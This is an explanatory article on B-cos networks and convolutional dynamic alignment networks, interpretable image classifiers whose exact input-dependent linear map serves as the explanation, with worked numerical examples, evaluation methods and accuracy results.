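# Neural networks built so that their exact input-dependent linear map explains each prediction: B-cos networks and related designs

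## How a network's output can be written as a weighted sum of its input

B-cos networks are neural networks, mostly image classifiers, in which every output equals a weighted sum of the input values and training pushes the weights to resemble whatever in the input produced the output. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele proposed the design in *B-cos Networks* (2022), after pursuing the same aim with a different building block in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021). Both designs rely on the older algebraic fact that many ordinary networks already compute a weighted sum of their input, with weights that change from one input to the next. In ordinary networks, though, these weights are very hard to interpret.

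### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, becomes a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight learned in training and adds up the products. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class it can choose from, such as goldfinch or streetcar. A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

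A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing if each one only computed weighted sums. Networks therefore put a non-linear step between layers. Image networks usually use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2), output = h1 + 2·h2

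The input (3, 1) gives h1 = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 and h2 = ReLU(1) = 1, so the output h1 + 2·h2 is 4. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged here, so the output simplifies to (x1 − x2) + 2·x2 = x1 + x2. The weights are therefore (1, 1), and 1·3 + 1·1 = 4. For the input (1, 3), the first ReLU turns 1 − 3 = −2 into zero and the second gives 3, so the output is 6. Only the term 2·x2 remains, so the weights are (0, 2), and 0·1 + 2·3 = 6. In both cases the weighted sum equals the network's output exactly, but the weights depend on the input.

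The same bookkeeping works at any size. For a fixed input each ReLU is either on or off, so it multiplies by 1 or by 0, and a whole layer of ReLUs becomes a matrix D(x) with ones and zeros on its diagonal. If W1 to WL are the weight matrices of the L layers, and no layer adds a constant, the output is

WL · D(L−1)(x) · … · W2 · D1(x) · W1 · x

and everything to the left of the final x multiplies out into one matrix. That matrix is the dynamic linear map, W(x), and a network that computes its output as W(x)x is dynamic linear. For an image classifier W(x) has one row per class, and each row has one entry per input value, so anyone can display a row as a picture. ReLUs are not the only parts that fit this form. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, count pooling, attention and normalisation among the layers whose computation, at a fixed input,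 is a matrix (sometimes with an added constant) applied to what comes in.

### Contributions that add up

Multiplying each input value by its weight in W(x) gives the contribution map. For (3, 1) the map is (3, 1), and for (1, 3) it is (0, 6). The entries of the map add up exactly to the output, a property called completeness. For a photograph, one usually adds the contributions of the colour channels at each pixel and shows positive totals in red and negative ones in blue. Each class has its own row in W(x), and therefore its own map.

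A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum whatever the input, so it is not part of any input value's contribution. If the small network added 5 to its output, the input (3, 1) would give 9, but the two input values' contributions would still add up to 4.

Biases deep inside a network are harder to handle because the ReLUs after them switch them on and off, so the leftover bias term b(x) varies with the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that b(x) equals the sum, over all biases, of each bias times the output's sensitivity to it. They include the implicit biases from batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages collected during training, and observe that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a network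 that keeps only its bias term still gets more than 30% of answers right on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes where guessing would get 1%.

A linear model with D inputs has D weights and one bias, D + 1 numbers in all, but a map with one entry per input has room for only D. From this, Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no such map can both be complete and depend only on which linear piece the input falls in. (Their notion of completeness is looser than the one here: they ask only that some function recover the output from the map and the input, whereas a contribution map must do so by addition.) Without biases, W(x) fully describes the piece, so the obstacle goes away. The designs that follow therefore drop the biases, which takes some care with normalisation layers. The effect on performance is less clear. Böhle, Singh and colleagues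 (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, cite work in which removing biases barely changed performance on some tasks, while Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, warn that bias-free models can lose a good deal of performance.

In a ReLU network, a single backward pass computes the row of W(x) for a given logit. That row is the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, which measures how fast the logit changes as each input value changes slightly. The two are equal because a small enough change switches no ReLU on or off. Multiplying the gradient by the input is an explanation method called Input × Gradient, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) traces to Shrikumar and colleagues. In a bias-free ReLU network, Input × Gradient is identical to the contribution map.

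In dynamic linear networks, the gradient does not generally equal the weight W(x). For example, a unit that squares its input can be written as W(x)·x with W(x) = x, but its gradient is 2x, so gradient times input gives 2x², twice the output. The gradient includes the effect of the weight changing with x, while the dynamic linear map treats the weight as fixed. Satkiewicz and colleagues point out that the two differ for attention, layer normalisation and smooth variants of the ReLU. Where they differ, W(x) gives the complete map, since W(x)·x equals the output.

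### Why the exact weights look like noise

When a row of W(x) from an ordinary image classifier is displayed as a picture, it mostly looks like noise. This is partly because the weights have to cancel out the background as well as pick up the signal. Suppose one pixel records a signal plus some background light and a second pixel records only the background light. Subtracting the second pixel from the first recovers the signal, so the weights are (1, −1), and the second pixel gets a weight as large in magnitude as the first although it contains no signal. Böhle, Singh and colleagues make the general point that the weights of a linear classifier need not look like the signal when distractors, such as the background behind an object, are present. Ordinary training does not make the weights any cleaner, since standard objectives do not regularise input gradients, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated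 Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

Depth makes this problem worse. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with one input number, one output number and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradient at one input barely predicted the gradient at the next. They proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer. Roughly, only half of the units in each layer that are on for one input are also on for the other, so the fraction of paths through the network that both inputs share shrinks towards zero with depth. Skip connections, which add a layer's input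 to its output, greatly slow this decay. The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to shrink during training, so it explains trained classifiers less well. It also describes how the weights change from one input to another, which is slightly different from how grainy they are across a single image.

Some of the noise in a network's gradient comes from the layers that shrink the image. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example in which a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves two pixels at a time over a 16 by 16 image of ones. One pixel in every block of four is multiplied by −1, so the gradient shows a regular pattern of dots that has nothing to do with the image. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, has a similar effect. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) finds that max-pooling adds high-frequency patterns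 to the gradient in a standard 50-layer image network, while average pooling removes them.

Researchers dispute whether the rest of the grain is noise. *SmoothGrad* (2017) suggests that it may come from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives, and reduces it by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the resulting maps. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the grain reflects how sharply the network actually reacts to fine detail. On four image datasets, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero, and found that sharper bends produced grainier gradients. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, their measure of graininess was 0.390 for the ordinary ReLU and 0.202 for a softened one.

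If they are right, averaging away the grain produces a picture of a smoother function than the one that made the prediction. SmoothGrad lowered the measure from 0.390 to 0.286 on the ReLU network without changing the network. The experiment with the softened ReLU is more informative, because the picture became cleaner and was still the exact gradient.

Training can have this effect too. Adversarial training shows a network images with small changes chosen to fool it, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the gradients of networks trained this way line up with features that people perceive, such as edges. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested on four image benchmarks whether large gradients mark the features that matter for the task. They found that large gradients marked these features reasonably well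 in adversarially trained networks but could fail badly to do so in standard ones. An unreadable W(x) is therefore a result of the usual network designs and training methods, both of which can be changed.

### Changing the network

Post-hoc explanations, such as those from SmoothGrad, are computed by a separate method after a model has been trained. Most work on explaining classifiers has gone into such methods. In both their papers, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele instead keep the simplest explanation available, the exact linear map, and redesign the network to make that map interpretable.

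These designs rely on alignment, the cosine of the angle between a weight vector and its input, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Each design limits a unit's output and lets the unit approach that limit only when its weights align with its input. A classifier can lower its training error only by producing large logits for correct classes, so training has to turn the weights towards patterns typical of those classes, an effect called alignment pressure. In the two-pixel example, this pressure works against the solution (1, −1), because those weights align poorly with any input in which both pixels are bright. Subtracting the background was the right answer there, so alignment pressure may well reduce accuracy.

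### Scoring a contribution map

Most papers in this line of work report a score from the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele adapted in 2021 from an earlier pointing test. Researchers tile images of different classes into a grid, run the classifier on the grid, and compute a contribution map for each class. The score for a class is the sum of the positive contributions on its own tile divided by the sum of all positive contributions. Negative contributions are ignored. For example, if the positive contributions to the goldfinch logit total 6 on the goldfinch tile and 2 on the other tiles, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A map whose positive contributions all fall on the correct tile scores 1. A map that scatters its contributions at random scores 1/n² on average on an n by n grid, which is 0.25 for two by two and about 0.11 for three by three.

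The game is appealing because the right answer is known in advance, since the evidence for a goldfinch ought to lie on the goldfinch tile. The grids use images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence, because no map can be expected to find a bird that the network fails to recognise. For the B-cos papers, Böhle and colleagues built 500 such grids and slightly smoothed most of the maps before scoring them, so that neighbouring positive and negative values partly cancel. The score does not depend on where in a tile the evidence lies. If a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, a map that highlights only the water gets a perfect score. Such a map may describe the network correctly, but a high score does not show that the network uses the object.

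Another test, pixel removal, ranks the pixels of an image by their contribution to the score of a class, deletes them from the least important upwards, and tracks the score. If the ranking is right, the score should hold steady for a long while, or even rise at first as pixels that counted against the class disappear. Böhle and colleagues chose this order in 2021 because deleting the most important pixels first puts artefacts where the network is most sensitive. Artefacts remain a weakness in either order, because a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything the network was trained on. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that the result depends on what fills the holes and on the order of removal. Retraining the network on the damaged images would avoid this problem, but Srinivas and Fleuret object that the retrained network may pick up on parts of the image that the original ignored.

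### Exact, readable, faithful

A map W(x) is exact if W(x)x equals the network's output, readable if a person can see what it shows, and faithful if it reflects what the output depends on. The literature often conflates these terms, especially "faithful". Böhle and colleagues write that a linear transformation faithfully summarises a B-cos network, and Satkiewicz and colleagues write "algebraically faithful", but both mean exact in the sense used here.

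An exact map is not always readable. The bias-free ReLU network's exact map is mostly visual noise, while SmoothGrad produces a cleaner map of a function slightly different from the network's. Less obviously, an exact map can also be unfaithful, as the small network from the beginning shows. At (1, 3), the exact contributions are 0 for x1 and 6 for x2, which suggests that setting x2 to zero would reduce the output to 0. The output instead falls to 1, because the first unit switches on when x2 is zero. Raising x1 from 1 to 5 while keeping x2 at 3 increases the output from 6 to 8, although the map gives x1 a weight of zero. The map describes the weighted sum that the network used for this one input, but not how the input selected those weights.

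How much that omission matters depends on how quickly W(x) changes nearby. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes the two extremes for gradients. If the function is known to be linear, its gradient at one point narrows down which function it is. If the function is linear with added noise, the gradient at a point is still exact there but gives no useful information about the rest of the function. B-cos networks fall somewhere between these extremes. One output can also have more than one complete map, so adding up to the output is not enough to identify the right one.

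## Convolutional dynamic alignment networks

In the convolutional dynamic alignment networks (CoDA networks) of Böhle and colleagues, every unit computes its weight vector from the input it receives. The length of this vector is limited, which creates pressure for it to align with the input. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the weights are fixed after training and the input only determines which units are switched off.

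### A unit that computes its own weights

The building block is the dynamic alignment unit (DAU), which computes

DAU(x) = g(ABx + b)ᵀ x = w(x)ᵀ x

Here x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B compresses them to r numbers, A expands these back to d, and b adds a constant to each. The network learns A, B and b during training. The function g then rescales the result without changing its direction, which gives the weight vector w(x). The output is a weighted sum of x's entries, but it is a non-linear function of x because the weights also depend on x.

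Unlike the biases that break completeness, the constants in b affect the output only through the weights, so the products of weights and input values still add up to the output exactly.

Keeping r, which Böhle and colleagues call the rank of the unit, small keeps the network to a manageable size. In the second layer of their small network, each unit takes as input a patch of 3 by 3 positions with 16 channels each, so d is 144, and r is 32. A full 144 by 144 matrix would have 20,736 entries for every unit, whereas A has 4,608. All units in a layer share a single B, which adds another 4,608 entries for the whole layer.

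Böhle and colleagues mainly study two choices of g:

L2(u) = u / ‖u‖

SQ(u) = L2(u) × ‖u‖² / (1 + ‖u‖²)

The first, L2, always returns a vector of length 1. The second, the squashing function, comes from the earlier capsule networks and returns a vector slightly shorter than 1 if u is long and close to zero if u is short. It shortens a vector of length 3 to 0.9 and one of length 0.1 to about 0.01. Squashing gave somewhat better accuracy on average, probably because L2 scales short vectors up to length 1.

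With either choice, w(x) is never longer than 1, so

DAU(x) = ‖w(x)‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(angle between x and w(x)) ≤ ‖x‖

A DAU with L2 can increase its output for a given input only by aligning its weights more closely with that input, whereas an ordinary unit can also do so by scaling up its weights.

### Eigenvectors and principal components

The output reaches its upper limit, the length of the input, only if w(x) points in the same direction as x. Since g does not change directions, ABx + b must also point that way, so ABx + b = λx for some positive number λ. When b is zero, x is an eigenvector of AB, a vector whose direction the matrix leaves unchanged. Böhle and colleagues use "eigenvector" for the general case too. When this condition holds, the unit outputs exactly ‖x‖ with L2 but only gets close to it with squashing.

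If r were as large as d, training could make AB the identity matrix. Every input would then be an eigenvector and every output would be maximal, but the weights would just copy the input and contain no information about what the network had learned. A smaller r prevents this because ABx must lie in an r-dimensional subspace.

A unit with two inputs, r = 1, L2 scaling and no b might have (0.6, 0.8) as its only available direction. The input (3, 4) has length 5 and lies along that direction, so the output is 5. The input (5, 0) is equally long, but the weights are still (0.6, 0.8), so the output is 3. In general, such a unit can output at most the length of the input's projection onto its subspace. The subspace that maximises its total output over a dataset is therefore the one on which the inputs' projections have the greatest total length.

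Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise data by a few directions, does something very similar. Leaving aside its usual first step of subtracting the mean, it finds the r directions that capture as much as possible of the inputs' squared lengths. Böhle and colleagues prove the connection by writing both as approximation problems. Suppose we want to replace each data point m by an approximation m′ of length 1, with all the approximations lying in one r-dimensional subspace. The squared error for one point is

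‖m‖² + 1 − 2 m·m′

Only the last term depends on m′, so minimising the total error means maximising the sum of the products m·m′. For a DAU with L2 and no b, that sum is its total output. PCA has no such restriction on length, so it reconstructs both the lengths and directions of the inputs. The DAU reconstructs only their directions, and very long inputs influence it less than they do PCA.

To illustrate this, they made 3,072 samples by adding random noise to three images of handwritten digits from MNIST, and trained a single DAU with r = 3 and no b to maximise its output on these samples. The three eigenvectors of AB came out as the three clean digits. Three directions can capture the digits, which recur, but not the noise, which differs from sample to sample. The result confirms that the unit stores frequent patterns, though matching the rank to the number of patterns made the test easier.

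A classifier needs patterns that distinguish the classes, which are not always the most frequent ones. Böhle and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of DAUs, one per digit, to classify noisy MNIST images. Each weight vector then resembled the particular digit shown and did not include the background noise, which is unrelated to the labels. The classifier mistook one 3 with an unusually long top stroke for a 5. The weights for class 3 were negative along that stroke, which plausibly explains the error.

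### From one unit to a network

A single layer of DAUs is a weak classifier, so CoDA networks stack several. In a convolutional layer, the same units move across the image, and each computes new weights for every patch it visits. As in a ReLU network, the layers multiply out into one matrix. If a1 is the output of the first layer, a2 that of the second and so on, this matrix is

W(x) = WL(a(L−1)) · … · W2(a1) · W1(x)

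There are no activation functions between the layers because the units are already non-linear. The networks in the paper have nine such layers and no skip connections or batch normalisation, and a final step sums each class's outputs over all positions. Stopping the same product at an earlier layer gives a contribution map for any unit inside the network.

Because no unit's output can exceed the length of its input, each logit has an upper limit that depends on the architecture but not on the learned parameters. A logit can approach this limit only if the units in every layer produce weights that align with their inputs.

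Training uses binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This loss decreases as the correct class's logit rises and as the other classes' logits fall. A dynamic alignment unit (DAU) produces a strongly negative output when its weights point away from the input, so the loss on the wrong classes also influences the angle between the weights and the input.

### Saturation and temperature

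Binary cross-entropy, however, puts little pressure on the weights to align once the network classifies the training images well, because the loss is then almost zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit z has magnitude 1 − σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns a logit into a probability. This magnitude is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.12 at z = 2, and below 0.01 at z = 5. A CoDA network can produce large logits while its weights are still poorly aligned, since many mediocre contributions add up.

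Böhle and colleagues counter this by dividing the network's output by a constant T, the temperature, before computing the loss. Suppose that the raw output for the correct class is 50. With T = 10 the logit is 5 and training has little left to gain. With T = 1000 the logit is 0.05, the pull is still 0.49, and the network can only raise the logit by aligning its weights better. Dividing by T scales the whole contribution map by the same factor, so the map stays exact and looks the same. (The loss also adds a fixed constant to each logit, which the map leaves out.)

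They used large values of T. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, they set T to 1,000 for the network whose maps they tested. They set it to 6,400 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64 by 64 pixel images, and to 100,000 on a subset of ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs.

A second approach penalises the size of the entries of W(x) by adding their average absolute value to the loss. This requires two additional passes through the network at every training step, so it was tested only on CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, the contribution maps in this experiment were noisy, so the bound on the weights was not enough by itself to make them readable. Even a small penalty made them sharp. Stronger penalties kept improving localisation but made the predictions less robust to removing pixels, which did not happen when T was raised.

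### Six channels for colour

A black pixel stored as (0, 0, 0) contributes nothing, whatever its weights. DAUs make this worse because their outputs can grow with the length of the input, so training would favour bright regions. Böhle and colleagues therefore store each pixel as six numbers, (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b), with each colour value between 0 and 1. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so they have the same length. Black and white pixels still have some advantage over mid-grey ones, which have length 1.22 in this encoding, compared with 1.73 for black and white.

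The six-channel encoding also gives every colour its own direction, a benefit that Böhle and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper on B-cos networks, where they use the encoding again. In the ordinary encoding, a dark orange and a bright orange can point in the same direction and differ only in length. In the six-channel encoding, dividing the first number in any positive multiple of (r, 1−r) by the sum of the two recovers r. The direction of the weights at each pixel is therefore enough to turn a row of W(x) back into a coloured picture, without the original image.

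### Accuracy

The networks performed well on small images compared with the standard classifiers of the time. The table gives the main results from the 2021 paper. "Augmentation" means training also used randomly distorted copies of the images.

| Dataset | CoDA network | Accuracy | Accuracy of conventional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small, 8 million parameters | 93.8% | VGG-19 91.5%, ResNet-56 93.6%, WideResNet-28-2 94.9% |
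| CIFAR-10, augmentation | medium, 28 million | 96.5% | WideResNet-28-2 95.8% |
| TinyImageNet | extra large, 62 million | 54.4% | ResNet-34 52.0%, ResNet-110 56.6%, WideResNet-40-20 63.8% |
| TinyImageNet, augmentation | extra large, 62 million | 58.4% | VGG-16 56.4% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, augmentation | large, 48 million | 76.5% | ResNet-50 79.2% |

Self-explaining neural networks, an earlier attempt at building the explanation into the model, had reached 78.5% on CIFAR-10. The comparisons with conventional networks are rough, because all but the last come from other papers with their own training recipes. *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, September 2021), the extended version of the paper, quotes 93.4% for VGG-19 from a different publication, nearly two points above the earlier figure.

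The ImageNet comparison is the most trustworthy because Böhle and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 themselves, four times, using exactly the same procedure as for the CoDA network. The CoDA network scored 2.2 points below the worst of these runs and 2.7 below the best. The researchers had not tuned either architecture for the task, so tuning could shrink or widen the gap.

Raising the temperature also lowers accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, the best model, at T = 10, classified 93.6% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the model at T = 1000 classified 93.2% correctly, a difference of 40 images. The localisation score increased clearly with T.

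### Do the maps find the right image?

Böhle and colleagues ran the grid pointing game on 3×3 grids, 500 from CIFAR-10 and 250 from TinyImageNet. They compared the network's contribution maps with post-hoc explanations of the same network, including plain gradients, Input × Gradient, Grad-CAM (which produces a coarse heat map from a late layer) and several methods that cover up parts of the image. The contribution maps scored highest on both datasets.

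This comparison favours the contribution maps to some extent, because training had optimised the linear map but none of the alternatives. Böhle and colleagues therefore also ran the post-hoc methods on an ordinary ResNet-56 with a similar accuracy of 93.4%, and the CoDA maps still localised better. But a comparison across two models is hard to interpret, because one may have learned more class-specific features.

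The pixel-removal test deleted up to a quarter of the pixels, starting with the least important. The contribution maps ranked pixels about as well as the methods that cover up patches, which is a good result because those methods measure nearly the same thing as the test. When the most important pixels were deleted first, the network's confidence fell fastest under the contribution maps' ranking. Deleting a pixel meant setting all six of its channels to zero, a value that no colour has in this encoding. The deletion is therefore unnatural, but it removes the pixel's contribution exactly, so any other change in the output comes from changes in W(x).

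They also applied a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, which replaces the learned parameters with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned. The contribution maps changed markedly with each randomized layer. The only evidence for this is example pictures, and the check is weak, since any map computed from the network's own matrices should pass it.

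By eye, the maps look much finer than Grad-CAM's and highlight roughly the same regions. In photographs of peacocks, the positive contributions lie on the eyespots of the feathers, which are too small for Grad-CAM to resolve.

### Training cost and the extended paper

A CoDA network took about as long as a typical ResNet to make a prediction, but much longer to train. Böhle and colleagues reported no result for the full ImageNet dataset, with its 1,000 classes, citing long training times. Much of the computation comes from calculating an explicit weight vector for every unit at every position.

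The extended paper avoids this calculation. For a unit without b, the length of ABx is never more than ‖A‖·‖Bx‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Dividing by this upper bound instead of the true length keeps the weights no longer than 1, and it allows the unit to compute its output as

eDAU(x) = (Bx)ᵀ(A′ᵀx) / ‖Bx‖, with A′ = A / ‖A‖

Both vectors in the product have only r entries, so the output can be computed without forming all d weights. The limit is stricter than before because, unless A has rank 1, the norm of the weight vector is always below 1 and the output cannot reach ‖x‖, even for a perfectly aligned input.

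In a test on ImageNet images, Böhle and colleagues found that the new version needed 9.7 GB of memory, compared with 30.0 GB for squashing, and completed about 8,000 training steps in 8.7 minutes instead of 14.1. It also scored 94.0% on CIFAR-10, against 93.2% for the squashing network at T = 1000. They attribute the gain to the units no longer having to share B.

They also replaced the six-channel encoding with a small learned layer that turns each 3 by 3 patch into 32 numbers, which gave 94.1%. The contributions then belong to these numbers, not to pixels. When they deleted patches in order of least importance, confidence held up as expected. When they deleted only the centre pixel of each patch in the same order, confidence dropped sooner, a difference that a heat map drawn over the photograph would not show.

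To scale to the full ImageNet dataset, Böhle and colleagues kept the early layers of a trained ResNet, with their weights frozen, and trained CoDA layers in place of the later ones. On CIFAR-10, all four hybrid networks matched or slightly beat the original ResNet-56's accuracy of 93.4%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.1% for the original ResNet-50 to 74.7% with the last two segments replaced, 73.3% with three, 71.7% with four and 71.4% with five.

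The hybrids also provide the best evidence that dynamic linearity alone doesn't make a network's linear maps useful, and that training under alignment pressure does. A ResNet is dynamic linear too, so one can compute the linear contributions of any layer's output to a logit. Böhle and colleagues computed these contributions at several depths and scored each map with the grid pointing game. The maps localised well as long as only CoDA layers lay between the chosen layer and the logit, but the score dropped as soon as the calculation included a ResNet block.

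For the ImageNet hybrids, the good maps therefore reach only the features of the frozen ResNet, not the pixels. Pixel-level maps for all of ImageNet came later, with the B-cos transform, which fits into standard architectures. Böhle and colleagues used it to exceed 80% accuracy in 2023.

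## The B-cos transform in convolutional networks

A CoDA network is slow to train largely because every unit computes a new weight vector at every position. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues replaced this unit with a simpler one. Its weights have a fixed direction after training, as in an ordinary network, and the input changes only their length. The new unit can replace an ordinary one, so they could build B-cos versions of existing image classifiers and train them on the full ImageNet dataset.

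### One unit by hand

An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights w and its input x, which equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(x, w), where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between them. The B-cos transform first scales the weights to length 1, written ŵ. It then multiplies the dot product by the absolute cosine raised to the power B − 1:

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The exponent B is a hyperparameter set before training. The dot product already contains one cosine, so the output has magnitude ‖x‖ · |cos(x, ŵ)|^B and the same sign as the cosine. At B = 1, the extra factor |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) equals 1, which leaves a dot product with unit-length weights.

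For the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5, the weights (1, 0) give a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6. The output is 3 at B = 1, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 at B = 2, and about 1.4 at B = 2.5. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point the same way as x, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5 for every B. Making the weights longer doesn't increase the output, because the unit scales (10, 0) down to (1, 0) and again gives 1.8 at B = 2.

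No weights can produce more than 5, the length of the input. Dynamic alignment units (DAUs) have the same limit, but B also controls how quickly a unit's output falls as the angle between its weights and the input grows. The output drops to half its maximum at 60 degrees when B = 1, at 45 degrees when B = 2, and at about 41 degrees when B = 2.5.

The B-cos unit is dynamic linear, with weights w(x) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) · ŵ. For x = (3, 4), ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, the weights are (0.6, 0), and the two input components contribute 1.8 and 0, which sum to the output of 1.8. The weights always point in the direction of ŵ, whereas the weights of a DAU can change direction with the input. Each B-cos unit therefore stores a single pattern, and the input determines how strongly that pattern is weighted.

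Böhle and colleagues found that a 2018 paper, *Decoupled Networks*, had already tried an equivalent of the B = 2 version of the transform to improve performance. Their contribution was to use the transform for interpretability and to show that it works on a large dataset.

### From a decision boundary to a prototype

Raising B changes which weights are best for a task. Böhle and colleagues show this with a single unit that has to recognise a red cluster of points in two dimensions. They compare two tasks that share the red cluster but place the other class in different positions. At B = 1, the best weights differ greatly between the tasks because they describe the boundary between the two classes. At high B, the best weights are the same in both tasks and point at the red cluster.

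A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a unit should give a high output for x = (3, 4) and a low one for a second input of the same length. The second input is (5, 0) in one task and (0, 5) in the other. As a rough stand-in for minimizing the training loss, we look for the weights that maximize the gap between the two outputs.

| B | Angle between best weights and x, second input (5, 0) | Same angle, second input (0, 5) | Angle between the two solutions |
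|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63° | 72° | 135° |
| 2 | 18° | 27° | 45° |
| 10 | under 1° | 3° | 4° |

At B = 1, the best weights for the first task are about (−0.45, 0.89), the direction of the difference between the two inputs. They give 2.2 for x and −2.2 for (5, 0). These weights separate the inputs well but do not resemble x, much like the weights (1, −1) that subtract the background in the two-pixel example. At B = 10, weights that match x exactly give 5 for x and only 0.03 for (5, 0). Turning the weights further from the second input would barely improve the separation, so the best weights stay close to x.

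In the 2023 journal version of the paper, Böhle and colleagues call such weights "angular prototypes". The unit assigns an input to the class if the input looks like the weights. This makes the weights more useful as an explanation, because the explanation no longer depends much on which other classes were in the training set.

However, the output changes sign with the input, so a low output for (5, 0) counts as much as a high output for (−5, 0). From B = 2 upwards, the unit can achieve the same gap by pointing its weights roughly away from the second input and almost ignoring x. It would then recognise one class by the absence of the other. Whether a network learns prototypes of its classes therefore also depends on the loss.

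### Why training pushes weights towards class patterns

The argument that training encourages alignment in CoDA networks also applies to B-cos networks. Every logit has an upper limit, which it can approach only if the units in every layer align with their inputs. Binary cross-entropy falls as the correct class's logit rises. Since longer weights have no effect, training has to raise that logit by aligning the weights more closely with their inputs.

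Because the same weights must also work for many images, they can align well with all images of a class only by matching what those images have in common. Patterns that every class shares, such as a patch of sky, help little because they would also raise the logits of the wrong classes. This leaves patterns typical of one class or a few. A larger B strengthens the effect because badly aligned units pass on less of the signal.

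The loss contains another safeguard, a fixed constant added to every logit. On CIFAR-10 this constant is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so a network output of zero corresponds to a probability of 10% for each of the ten classes. The loss at that output is 2.30 for the correct class and only 0.11 for each wrong one. Finding evidence for the correct class therefore reduces the loss much more than pushing any one wrong logit far below zero. This favours the prototype solution but does not rule out the alternative. Böhle and colleagues later found that B-cos networks with normalisation layers could still rely on negative evidence, especially with many classes.

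In practice, the units' outputs are far below their limits. In a chain of nine units that each have a cosine of 0.6, about 1% of the signal remains at B = 1 and about 0.01% at B = 2. As Böhle and colleagues raised B, this decay shrank the outputs to zero and training suffered. They therefore multiplied the output of every layer by a constant, which grew from 0.56 at B = 1 to 100 at B = 2.5, and divided the final output by a temperature.

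These constants change the upper limit, but better alignment still raises the logit. We can therefore infer from this argument that training pushes toward better alignment, but not how well the weights end up aligned. *B-cos LM* (2025) measured alignment directly in language models and found that it was generally stronger at higher B, although some pairs of weights and inputs aligned very poorly at B = 2.5.

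### Collapsing the layers

A layer of B-cos units with input a computes W̃(a) · a. Each row of the matrix W̃(a) is one unit's weight vector ŵ, multiplied by that unit's own |cos(a, ŵ)|^(B−1). If a2, a3 and so on are the inputs to the later layers, the network computes

W̃L(aL) · … · W̃2(a2) · W̃1(x) · x

and the product of all the matrices in front of x is the dynamic linear map W(x).

For example, let the first layer have two units with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let B = 2. The input (3, 4) gives the outputs 1.8 and 5, and W̃1(x) has the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Let a single unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) follow. Its input (1.8, 5) has a cosine of 0.956 with these weights, so its dynamic weights are about (0.574, 0.765) and its output is 4.86. Multiplying the matrices gives

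W(x) = 0.574 · (0.6, 0) + 0.765 · (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.80, 0.61)

The contributions are 0.80 · 3 ≈ 2.41 and 0.61 · 4 ≈ 2.45, and they add up to 4.86.

When B is greater than 1, each layer is already non-linear, so the network needs no ReLU between layers. Computing a contribution map takes one forward and one backward pass.

### MaxOut and the conversion of standard networks

B-cos networks can work without further non-linear steps, but Böhle and colleagues found that they perform better with one. Most of their 2022 networks use MaxOut, in which each neuron consists of two B-cos units with separate weights and passes only the larger output to the next layer. For the input (3, 4) at B = 2, units with the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) output 1.8 and 5, so the neuron passes on 5. The neuron's row in the layer's matrix is the row of the unit with the larger output, so the network remains dynamic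 linear.

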